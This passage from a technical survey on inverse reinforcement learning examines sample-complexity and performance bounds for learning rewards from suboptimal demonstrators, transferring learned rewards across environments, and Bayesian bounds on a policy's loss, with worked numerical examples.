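The square root comes from dividing the states into two groups. A state is settled if the demonstrator takes the predicted action there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_1$. The other states account for at most a share $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1$ of visits at any step, since otherwise the overall error would exceed $\varepsilon$. Always playing the predicted action loses at most $\varepsilon_1H^2$ in the settled states, because an episode contains a disagreement there with probability at most $\varepsilon_1H$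 and then loses at most $H$. By the same reasoning, the loss from the other states is at most $(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1)H^2$. Choosing $\varepsilon_1=\sqrt\varepsilon$ minimizes the sum.

For a good demonstrator, the loss in settled states is much smaller. If an optimal demonstrator chooses between two buttons at random, both must be optimal, so always pressing one of them costs nothing. For a near-optimal demonstrator, consider a policy that plays the predicted action with probability $1-\varepsilon_1$ and the best available action otherwise. It does at least as well as the demonstrator. It also plays only predicted actions in at least a share $1-\varepsilon_1H$ of episodes and earns at most the optimum in the rest. Rearranging shows that always playing the predicted action loses at most

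$$\frac{\varepsilon_1H}{1-\varepsilon_1H}\,\Delta_E .$$

With $\varepsilon_1=1/(2H)$ the fraction equals 1, and adding the cost of the other states gives the second bound.

The performance difference lemma improves on both bounds. As shown earlier, it limits the gap for behaviour cloning to $\varepsilon H^2$ for any demonstrator, including one that chooses actions at random. With $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this limit is 0.01, compared with 2 for the general bound and 0.4 plus $\Delta_E$ for the bound on near-optimal demonstrators. The square root is thus an artefact of the proof, so comparing the two theorems does not show that good demonstrators need fewer demonstrations.

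If a demonstrator who is 0.5 short of optimal departs from its favourite action at most 1% of the time in every state, the inequality for settled states still guarantees that copying the favourite action over ten steps loses at most 0.06. The bound $\varepsilon H^2$ allows a loss of 1. None of these bounds helps when the demonstrator randomises heavily. For the optimal demonstrator with two equally good buttons, the classifier's error is one half however many demonstrations it has, although the learned policy is optimal.

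### Demonstrators of known quality

A flawed demonstrator can reveal information about the reward if the learner knows how flawed it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies one optimal demonstrator alongside several worse ones. For each worse demonstrator $i$, the learner knows an upper limit $\xi_i$ on how far its value falls below the optimal one's in any state. A reward is feasible only if the optimal demonstrator is optimal under it and every worse demonstrator stays within its limit.

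The worse demonstrators limit how bad their own actions can be. By the performance difference lemma, demonstrator $i$'s shortfall is the sum of the losses from its actions, each weighted by how often it takes the action. No single term can exceed $\xi_i$. If the demonstrator visits state $s$ an expected $d_i(s)$ times and takes action $a$ there with probability $\pi_i(a|s)$, the loss from that action is at most

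$$\frac{\xi_i}{d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)} .$$

Suppose an optimal demonstrator at the junction always presses left, and a second one presses left 90% of the time and is known to lose at most 1. A right press can lose at most $1/0.1=10$. It loses $8\theta$ if the street's reward is $\theta$ per step, so $\theta$ is at most 1.25. The optimal demonstrator alone would have shown only that $\theta$ is not negative. The second demonstrator would have added nothing if it had also always pressed left, or if the limit on its loss were so loose that every reward satisfied it.

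Using this extra information takes more samples, because the learner must estimate how often the worse demonstrators take each action, which is hard for rare actions. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound that adds a term of order $S\ln(1/\delta)\,q^2/(\varepsilon^2\pi_{\min})$ queries to the number usually needed to estimate the feasible set, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which these demonstrators play their actions and $q<1$ is the largest $\xi_i$ divided by $\pi_{\min}$. With 20 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the new term dominates only if $\pi_{\min}$ is below about 0.0003, ignoring constants. Sampling every state and action equally often matches the lower bound if no $\xi_i$ exceeds $\pi_{\min}$. For larger $\xi_i$, the upper bound grows by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and it is an open question whether any algorithm can avoid this.

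An upper limit on the demonstrator's shortfall can never exclude the zero reward, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. Lazzati and colleagues instead let the shortfall lie between $L$ and $U$, and a positive $L$ excludes the zero reward. At the junction, suppose the learner knows only that the 90% demonstrator's shortfall is between 0.7 and 1. If the street is the goal, the shortfall is $0.8\theta$, so $\theta$ lies between 0.875 and 1.25. But a small reward for the path, between 0.097 and 0.139 per step, also fits, because the demonstrator spends 7.2 fewer steps on the path than the best policy for reaching it.

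A second flawed demonstrator can reveal which place is the goal. Suppose this demonstrator presses left half the time and has a shortfall between 3.5 and 4.5. The shortfall would be 4 per unit of reward whichever place is the goal, so the reward must be between 0.875 and 1.125. Only the street reward fits both demonstrators. Neither is optimal, but the learner knows that the one who presses left more often is much better.

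Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set for a suboptimality range $[L,U]$ still requires at least as many queries to the demonstrator as there are states, even in a linear MDP. The proof again compares demonstrators who differ in a single state. With 1,000 states, $L=0$ and $U=0.05$, the two feasible sets differ only by 0.00005 at one end, so this requirement applies only if the learner needs the set to that precision. Their compatibility test avoids the requirement here too, and needs samples of the same order as for an optimal demonstrator.

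### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require any demonstrator to be optimal. Each of $K$ demonstrators has an occupancy measure $d^k$ and a declared upper limit $\epsilon^k$ on its suboptimality. The joint feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all $K$ limits, and linear constraints describe it exactly. The paper scales the occupancy measures to sum to 1. It also requires rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which excludes the zero reward but allows a constant one.

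Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of feasible rewards, and it does so exactly when its declared level is below the largest shortfall it would have under any reward still in the set. A simpler sufficient condition depends on which state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited. If they visited $Z$ pairs, a reward of $1/Z$ on each of those pairs and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it is always in the set. A new demonstrator that spends a share $\alpha$ of its time on other pairs falls $\alpha/Z$ short under that reward, so any declared level below $\alpha/Z$ rules the reward out. With 50 visited pairs and $\alpha=0.2$, any level below 0.004 is enough.

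To measure what remains, Kim and colleagues take the largest shortfall of the true optimal policy, with occupancy $d^*$, under any reward in the joint set. They bound this quantity in two ways, assuming in both cases that the declared levels do not exclude any of the target rewards. One bound depends on how close some mixture of the demonstrators comes to the optimal policy:

$$\min_{\lambda}\Big\{\Big\|\sum_k\lambda_kd^k-d^*\Big\|_1+\sum_k\lambda_k\epsilon^k\Big\},$$

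where the weights $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Under any reward in the set, a mixture's shortfall is the average of its members' shortfalls, so it is at most the average declared level. Since no reward exceeds 1, moving from the mixture to $d^*$ changes the return by at most the distance between them.

The other bound does not require any good demonstrator. It states that the largest shortfall is at most $\delta$ if the demonstrators can expose every wrong reward $\tilde r$, meaning one under which $d^*$ falls more than $\delta$ short. To expose $\tilde r$, there must be a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, such that demonstrator $k$'s shortfall under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of its limit, and $d^*$ leads demonstrator $k$ by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. The proof is one identity:

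$$\mathrm{short}(\tilde r,d^k)=\underbrace{\mathrm{short}(\tilde r,d^*)}_{>\,\delta}+\underbrace{(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d^k)}_{>\,0}+\underbrace{\mathrm{short}(r',d^k)}_{\ge\,\epsilon^k-\delta}>\epsilon^k .$$

The wrong reward therefore violates the limit of demonstrator $k$. Finitely many demonstrators are enough to rule out all wrong rewards, provided the condition also holds for rewards under which $d^*$ is exactly $\delta$ short of optimal.

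Ordinary coverage does not guarantee this condition. Suppose an episode is a single press on one of two equally likely panels, each with a right and a wrong button, and the true reward is 0.5 for each right button. One demonstrator is right only on the first panel and the other only on the second. Together they press every button, and each is 0.25 short of optimal. They are also 0.25 short under a reward of 0.5 for each *wrong* button, so that reward is in the joint set. Under it, the truly optimal policy falls 0.5 short, the largest shortfall possible. Adding a third demonstrator who is right three times out of four on each panel, with a declared level of 0.125, reduces the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall over the joint set to 0.17. The mixture bound gives 0.625, which is too loose to show this improvement.

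Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the declared levels by starting with generous ones and lowering them while monitoring validation performance. A level that is too low excludes the true reward. At the junction, for example, the demonstrator loses 0.8 under the true reward, so declaring that it loses at most 0.5 would rule that reward out.

### Choosing a reward and comparing with other methods

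A flat reward, equal for all states and actions, is in every joint set, and the optimal policy has no shortfall under it. Keeping the largest shortfall small therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned reward leads to a good policy. To avoid flat rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set under which the average demonstrator outperforms a poor baseline policy by the most. They also describe two optional constraints. One requires a minimum loss for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. The other uses known gaps between demonstrators. For example, if demonstrator A is at least 0.1 better than B, and B is at least 0.2 better than C, every remaining reward must separate the best and worst policies by at least 0.3.

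Their baselines combine all demonstrations into a single likelihood, and they construct a case in which each one fails. The maximum-entropy baseline fits one reward to soft-optimal demonstrators, with a temperature for each that depends only on its declared level. Suppose a good demonstrator presses the correct one of two buttons 99% of the time, and many others always press the wrong one. If the inverse temperature is 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the fitted reward favour the wrong button by at least 0.5. In the joint set, the good demonstrator's limit of 0.01 keeps that preference below 0.0102 however many bad demonstrators there are, because limits, unlike log-likelihoods, are not summed across demonstrators. The likelihood fails here because it wrongly models people who always press the wrong button as noisy seekers of the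 correct one.

The ranking baseline fits a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked trajectories. The counterexample has three buttons and four demonstrators. The best demonstrator always presses A, two mediocre ones almost always press B, and a bad one presses C. The rankings only place the first three above the bad one. Two of these comparisons favour B and one favours A, so the fitted reward assigns all of the reward to B. With one more comparison, placing the best demonstrator above a mediocre one, the fit would give A about 0.87 of the reward.

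Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments. The first used a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and ignored the rest. The numbers below are the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
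| The $k$-th knows $k$ portals | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the better test, because in the other case the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal. The measure has a weakness, since a flat reward would get a perfect score of zero. The results do not include the performance of a policy trained on the learned reward.

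In the second experiment, the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote the placeholder "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The rate was 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, which is worse than chance. Real annotators rarely mark their own mistakes with a placeholder, and the baseline answers that the method trained against contained only placeholders. The task is therefore easier than learning from people with different skills.

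### The wrong temperature

Entropy-regularised methods treat a demonstrator's mistakes as noise of a known temperature $\beta$. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens if the assumed value is wrong. Because only the ratio of reward to temperature affects behaviour, a demonstrator with weights $\theta^*$ and temperature $\beta_E$ behaves exactly like one with temperature $\beta$ and weights $(\beta/\beta_E)\,\theta^*$. The learner estimates these rescaled weights, and its loss, up to constants, is the usual statistical error plus

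$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}\le\Big(\frac{\beta}{\beta_E}-1\Big)^2\max_P\|\theta^*\|^2_{M_P},$$

where $M_P$ is the curvature of the optimal score at the true weights in environment $P$. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. The loss is measured by the score that includes the entropy bonus at the assumed temperature.

The square appears because the score is flat at its maximum. At the junction, the demonstrator's temperature is 3.64 and the true street reward is 1:

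| Assumed temperature | Learned street reward | Lost score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 1.1 | 0.008 |
| 20% too high | 1.2 | 0.029 |
| 40% too high | 1.4 | 0.107 |

In all three rows the learned policy still presses left 90% of the time, so the imitation gap is zero. It loses score because the learner's objective gives randomness more weight than the demonstrator's did. The best policy under the learner's objective would press left less often, 88% of the time in the first row and 83% in the last.

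Villin and colleagues' theorem covers only small mismatches, where the true and rescaled weights differ by at most $1/R$. Here $R=B_\phi H(H+1)/\beta$, and $B_\phi$ here bounds the length of the feature vector at a single step. At the junction this allows a temperature error of about 3%, although the quadratic pattern clearly continues beyond that. With the settings of their experiments (100 steps, $\beta=0.05$ and features of length at most 1), $R$ is 202,000, so weights of length 1 would require the temperature to be correct to within 0.0005%. With the same restriction, the analysis also covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. It does not cover a deterministic demonstrator, and approximating one with a very low temperature makes $R$ even larger.

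## Using the learned reward in a different environment

The usual argument for learning a reward instead of cloning a policy is that the reward can be reused in a new environment. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, so it can become useless when actions have different effects. A reward describes the goal, so a learner can use it to plan again. The bounds so far do not support this argument, because they all concern the environment in which the demonstrator acted.

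Suppose the reward has two weights, $w_1$ for the robot's first step on the street and $w_2$ for each later step there. The true weights are both 1. In the junction example the robot cannot leave the street, so every visit earns $w_1+9w_2=10$. The weights $(10.9,-0.1)$ give the same sum, so every policy earns the same total under both rewards. The learner therefore cannot distinguish them from any number of junction demonstrations, even if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the learner knows the temperature.

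In a second environment, the right button also works on the street, where it sends the robot to the path for good. The best policy under the true reward always presses left and earns 9. The best policy under $(10.9,-0.1)$ also goes to the street but leaves after one step, because each later step there has reward $-0.1$. It earns 0.9 under the true reward, 8.1 less than the best policy, although $(10.9,-0.1)$ leads to an optimal policy at the original junction.

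The *transfer suboptimality* of a learned reward $\hat r$ in an environment $P$ is

$$\mathrm{Sub}_P(\hat r)=\max_\pi J^\beta_P(r^*,\pi)-J^\beta_P(r^*,\hat\pi_P),$$

where $J^\beta_P$ is the score in $P$, including the entropy bonus, and $\hat\pi_P$ is the best policy for $\hat r$ in $P$. Without the bonus it is the ordinary regret, 8.1 in this example.

### Assuming that the environments are alike

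Some guarantees assume that this problem does not arise. According to *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024), a 2021 paper by Metelli and others on transferable rewards assumes that every reward that explains the demonstrator in the first environment also explains the demonstrator in the second. The weights $(10.9,-0.1)$ violate this assumption. The assumption may hold approximately when the two environments are very similar.

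Zhao and colleagues replace this with a condition on coverage. Let $C$ be the concentrability coefficient that compares a good policy's visits in the new environment with the source data from the first one. Their pessimistic algorithm needs on the order of $H^4SA\,C\ln\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $\ln\mathcal N$ is at most of order $S$ up to logarithms. For 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, $C=2.2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\ln\mathcal N=S$, that is about 35 million episodes, ignoring constants.

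Good coverage removes estimation error but leaves the reward ambiguous. If the source data come from a policy that presses left 90% of the time at the junction and picks a button at random elsewhere, $C$ is only 2.2 for the policy that always presses left in the second environment. But the guarantee still does not identify the correct reward among the feasible ones, and the data do not distinguish the true weights from $(10.9,-0.1)$.

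### Choosing an average reward

Under this ambiguity, a learner can make its worst-case loss finite only by restricting the rewards to a bounded set. Let $u$ be the unknown value of $w_2$, so that $w_1=10-9u$. In the second environment, a policy that stays on the street loses $8.1|u|$ if $u$ is negative, and a policy that leaves after one step loses $8.1u$ if $u$ is positive. No policy avoids both losses, and the demonstrations place no limit on $u$, so without such a restriction the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make the same point about feasible reward sets in general in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

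With $u$ between −1 and 1, the most cautious policy stays on the street half the time and loses at most 4.05. Lazzati and Metelli object that such policies can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute. They also object that the choice of bounded set introduces a bias of unclear size.

They propose instead to minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. The loss of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $r$ is $J^*_r-J_r(\pi)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is linear in $r$, so averaging the second term over rewards gives the total reward of $\pi$ under the average reward. Planning with that average, the *reward centroid*, therefore minimises the average loss. If $u$ is uniform between −1 and 2, its average is 0.5 and the robot stays on the street. Staying has an average loss of 1.35, compared with 5.4 for leaving.

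The result still depends on the set. If $u$ ranged from −2 to 1, the robot would leave the street and lose 8.1 under the true reward. A uniform distribution over all rewards between −1 and 1 also makes some demonstrator policies more likely than others. Lazzati and Metelli design sets without this bias, derive formulas for their centroids, and estimate the centroids from recorded demonstrations. Their method gives a principled choice when no other information is available, but a small average loss does not bound the loss under $r^*$.

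### Directions that demonstrations can identify

Some changes to the reward affect behaviour in one environment and not in another. For a linear reward with weights $\theta$, let $M_P(\theta)$ be the Hessian from the fast-rate theorem, computed in environment $P$. The *identifiable directions* in $P$ are those in which this curvature is non-zero. (Formally, they form the image of $M_P(\theta)$.) At the junction, with the true weights and $\beta\approx3.64$,

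$$M=0.0158\begin{pmatrix}1&9\\9&81\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps the change $(9,-1)$ to zero, so only the direction $(1,9)$ is identifiable. Flat directions come from potential shaping and from rewards in states that no policy can reach.

Another environment can provide the information about the weights that the junction does not. Suppose the robot starts on the street and its first press decides whether it stays for the ten remaining steps or leaves for good. The demonstrator's choice then depends only on $w_2$. The learner can combine $w_2$ from this environment with $w_1+9w_2$ from the junction to calculate both weights.

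Cao and others (2021) and Rolland and others (2022) gave the general condition for recovering the reward from two environments when the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. With $S$ states, the shaping rewards of one environment form a space of $S$ dimensions, one for each state's potential. This space contains the constant rewards in every environment, and adding a constant never changes behaviour in the discounted problems these papers study. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their shaping spaces have only the constant rewards in common, which means that the two spaces together span $2S-1$ dimensions.

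### Environments that barely differ

With finite data, this yes-or-no condition is unreliable. In the street example, the flat directions of the two environments are $(9,-1)$ and $(1,0)$, only 6 degrees apart. If the demonstrations determine $w_1+9w_2$ to within 0.5 and $w_2$ to within 0.1, the error in $w_1$ can be as large as $0.5+9\times0.1=1.4$, which is more than the true value of $w_1$.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an extreme example with two states, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. Actions have no effect on where the agent goes in the first environment and a tiny effect in the second. The pair satisfies the condition, yet the demonstrators in both environments are nearly optimal for the negative of the true reward. In a third environment, where actions have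 a larger effect, the policy for that negative reward scores 4.81 below the best, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10.

They measure the difference between environments by principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first angle between two shaping spaces is always zero because both contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, shows how close the spaces come to sharing anything else. If both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, its transfer suboptimality in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

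$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the regularisation and the reward class. By this formula, an angle of 6 degrees makes the bound about 160 times larger than a right angle does.

The constants are far worse. For the ordinary entropy bonus, the bound contains the factors $A^{2+1/(1-\gamma)}$ and $e^{2R/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $R$ the largest reward. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=\beta=1$, their product is about $2\times10^{12}$. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. The theorem is useful for showing which pairs of environments help, but not for choosing a sample size.

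A single demonstrator can be enough if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one. The bound then contains a term that is proportional to $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$ and does not shrink with more demonstrations, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments.

In a gridworld test, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recorded one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind, and then used the learned reward in a south wind. A stronger wind makes the two training environments more different, and the reward transferred better when the wind was stronger, as the theorem predicts.

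### Choosing where the demonstrator acts

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the training environments. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks one from a finite set $\mathcal P$, and the demonstrator provides $m$ trajectories there. The goal is a small transfer suboptimality in the worst environment of the set. The analysis assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, that the demonstrator is soft-optimal at a known temperature, and that the learner can compute soft-optimal policies in every environment. (A wrong temperature adds the bias described earlier.)

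After $k$ rounds, the learner minimises the sum of the min-max losses from the environments visited so far, ignoring the flat directions of each. The accumulated information is $I_k=\sum_{i\le k}M_{P_i}(\theta^*)$. Once it is large enough, the estimate $\theta_k$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\theta_k-\theta^*\|^2_{I_k}\le\rho_k^2,\qquad \rho_k^2\approx\frac{40\,d_*}{m}\ln\frac{3d_*km}{\beta\delta},$$

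with $d_*$ an effective dimension similar to the one in the fast-rate theorem. This is a confidence ellipsoid, narrow in directions with much information and wide in the others.

The transfer suboptimality depends on how the ellipsoid lies relative to the directions that matter in $P$. The *information gain* $g_k(P)$ is the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions, between the curvature in $P$ and the accumulated information. Villin and colleagues prove that

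$$\mathrm{Sub}_P(\theta_k)\le g_k(P)\,\rho_k^2 .$$

The left-hand side is roughly half the squared weight error, measured by the curvature in $P$. Measuring the error by $I_k$ instead multiplies it by at most $g_k(P)$.

For example, suppose the learner has watched 50 demonstrations at the junction and 50 in the environment that starts on the street. The information gain is then 0.02 for each environment. In a third environment, a single press decides whether the robot spends one step on the street or none, so only $w_1$ matters. The information gain there is 0.155, so the bound on suboptimality is nearly eight times as large. If the learner can watch the demonstrator in the third environment, it should do so next.

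The algorithm follows this rule, but the true gains depend on the unknown $\theta^*$, so it starts with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the environments until the estimated gains are within a constant factor of the true ones. Then, in the active phase, it always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain.

The proof that this works tracks the determinant of $I_k$. A round in an environment with gain $g$ multiplies the determinant by at least $1+g$. The information in any one direction grows at most in proportion to $k$, so with $d_U$ identifiable directions the logarithm of the determinant can grow only by about $d_U\ln k$. This limits the sum of the gains. Gains never rise as information accumulates, so the latest gain is at most of the order of the average, $d_U\ln k$ divided by the number of active rounds. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and $m$ is not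 too large, the result is

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathrm{Sub}_P(\theta_n)\lesssim\frac{d_*\,d_U}{nm}$$

up to logarithms. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through them, the same analysis gives $d_*|\mathcal P|/(nm)$, which is worse if there are more environments than identifiable directions.

For an environment outside the training set, the bound has an additional bias term proportional to that environment's curvature in directions that no training environment identifies, multiplied by the square of the largest allowed length of the weight vector. Only a better set of training environments can reduce this term. The theorem doesn't require the source data to cover the places a good policy visits in the target environment, whereas the bound of Zhao and colleagues does.

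The $1/n$ rate applies to the score with the entropy bonus. As in a single environment, it does not imply a $1/n$ rate for the plain reward.

The theorem also requires an extremely long warm-up. With the paper's experimental settings, about 100 identifiable directions and $\delta=0.05$, the information in every identifiable direction has to reach at least $2\times10^{14}$. One demonstration adds at most 200,000, so the warm-up would take more than a billion rounds. The theorem does not cover the experiments, which ran for 100 rounds in total and used one third of them for warm-up.

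### Results in random problems and mazes

The first experiment used randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions, and sets of ten training environments. Every method did about equally well when all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward. Otherwise, the choice of environments mattered. The table shows the worst transfer suboptimality, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of training environments differed by similar amounts. In the "unevenly different" sets, some environments were much more isolated than others.

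| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Compared with cycling, active choice made little difference when the environments differed evenly but reduced the loss by about a third when they differed unevenly. A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy in both columns, so learning a reward gave no advantage without varied demonstrations.

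The second experiment used 100 mazes on a 7 by 7 grid, with the same three goals in each. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

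The theorem does not predict this advantage. The mazes have 245 state-action features, and a nearly empty maze identifies roughly 200 or more directions. This exceeds the number of mazes, so the bound for active choice is no better than the bound for cycling. The warm-up did not help in practice either. In the unevenly different sets, a warm-up of one third of the rounds raised the final loss by about 15%.

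Villin and colleagues also tested a version that selects all the environments before seeing any demonstration. It remained competitive in the random problems but did worse than cycling in the mazes. They tested only small problems in which the learner could compute every policy exactly. Larger problems would require approximate planning in each environment, and Villin and colleagues suggest neural-network features with a linear last layer as a next step.

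## Bounds computed from the demonstrations at hand

Most of the bounds so far depend on how many demonstrations there are, but not on what the demonstrator did in them. They must hold for the worst-case reward and demonstrator, so they are very loose when there are only a few demonstrations. For example, if rewards have 8 features, $\gamma=0.9$ and the weights' absolute values sum to 1, no policy can lose more than 10. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated Syed and Schapire's Hoeffding-type bound in this setting and got 142.59 for a single demonstration. By the same figures, the bound takes about 200 demonstrations to fall to 10, so it is uninformative up to that point.

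Brown and Niekum's alternative uses the recorded actions. It gives little weight to rewards that would make those actions improbable, and it bounds how much a given policy could lose under the others.

### A distribution over rewards

Their method builds on Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it on the demonstrations $D$ to get the posterior:

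$$P(r\mid D)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{c\,Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q^*_r(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the total reward, with no entropy bonus, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. The inverse temperature is $c$, so a larger $c$ means a more reliable demonstrator.

Suppose the only candidates at the junction are a reward of 1 for the street and a reward of 1 for the path, each with prior probability one half. With $c\approx0.275$, the demonstrator presses the better button 90% of the time, so each left press multiplies the odds of the street reward by 9. The probability of the street reward is 90% after one left press and 98.8% after two.

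The policy that always presses left has loss $J^*_r-J_r(\pi)=0$ if the street is the goal and 8 if the path is. The smallest $b$ such that the loss is at most $b$ with probability 95% is 8 after one demonstrated left press and 0 after two. This $b$ is the 95% quantile of the loss, also called its value-at-risk. It measures regret against the best policy, so it can fall below the demonstrator's own loss of 0.8.

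A quantile ignores the size of whatever lies beyond it. After two presses there is still a 1.2% chance of losing 8.

### The quantile step by step

With many possible rewards, nobody can write the posterior down, so Brown and Niekum sample from it:

1. **Sample rewards.** A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler wanders through the space of weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Every weight vector has absolute values summing to 1. The sampler takes 10,000 steps, discards the first 100 and keeps every 20th, which leaves about 495 rewards.
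2. **Compute losses.** For each sampled reward, the algorithm finds the optimal policy and records how far the evaluated policy falls short of it.
3. **Sort and pick.** The algorithm sorts the 495 losses in ascending order and returns one near the top.

The 95% point of the sorted list is position 471, since $0.95\times495=470.25$. That is only an estimate of the true quantile, and it is too low about half of the time. The correction uses the fact that each independent sample falls below the true quantile with probability 0.95. The number that do so has mean 470.25 and standard deviation $\sqrt{495\times0.95\times0.05}=4.85$. For 95% confidence, Brown and Niekum go 1.645 standard deviations higher:

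$$k=\big\lceil 470.25+1.645\times4.85-\tfrac12\big\rceil=478.$$

The bound is the 478th smallest loss, which is the 18th largest. This formula relies on a normal approximation. The exact binomial calculation gives position 478 a confidence of 93.8%, so at least 95% confidence requires position 479.

A sampled loss can serve as a 95%-confidence upper bound on a quantile only if there are enough samples. The largest of $N$ losses exceeds the 95% quantile with probability $1-0.95^N$, which reaches 95% at $N=59$. The same confidence for the 99% quantile requires 299 samples.

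The 95% quantile in this procedure expresses uncertainty about the reward, which only better demonstrations can reduce. The 95% confidence level instead accounts for random sampling error, and more computing time can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

### How tight the bounds were, and how often they held

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random 9 by 9 gridworlds with 8 terrain types and drew the true weights at random. The demonstrator was optimal, and each demonstration lasted 100 steps. They evaluated the policy produced by Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm.

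| Demonstrations | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |
| Share of cases in which the bound held | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text describes the quantile figures as average errors (bound minus true loss), so the bounds themselves may be slightly higher. Brown and Niekum calculate that the Hoeffding-type bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to match what their method gets from one. Their printed formula gives about 11,800, which hardly weakens the comparison.

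The method can evaluate any policy, including one written by hand. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies using a single demonstration of safe driving. The bound was 0.85 for the safe policy, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler bound, the largest difference in any feature total between the policy and the demonstration, ranked the safe policy last because that policy kept to the right lane while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and lane features are active far more often than collisions.

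A similar check works when people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), a policy that does nothing in the Atari game Breakout had a high average return over the posterior, but the 5% quantile of its return was lower than that of a policy that averaged only 2 points in the real game.

### Deciding when to stop

A learner that can bound its own loss can also tell the demonstrator when to stop. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the bound after every demonstration and stop when it falls below a threshold. They divide the loss by that of a policy that acts at random:

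$$\frac{J^*_r-J_r(\pi)}{J^*_r-J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{rand}})}.$$

The random policy loses 4 at the junction, so the demonstrator's loss of 0.8 becomes 20%, and always pressing the wrong button scores 200%.

They tested thresholds from 10% to 50% in a gridworld, a driving task, a lunar lander and a task of steering around lava. The F1 score, which is 1 when a method never stops too early or too late, was close to 1 in the first two tasks for every threshold. They also compared the method with two simple rules. Stopping when the learned policy had not changed for a few demonstrations scored much lower. Stopping when the policy agreed with held-out demonstrations gave F1 scores that were not significantly different from the method's, but it needed more data.

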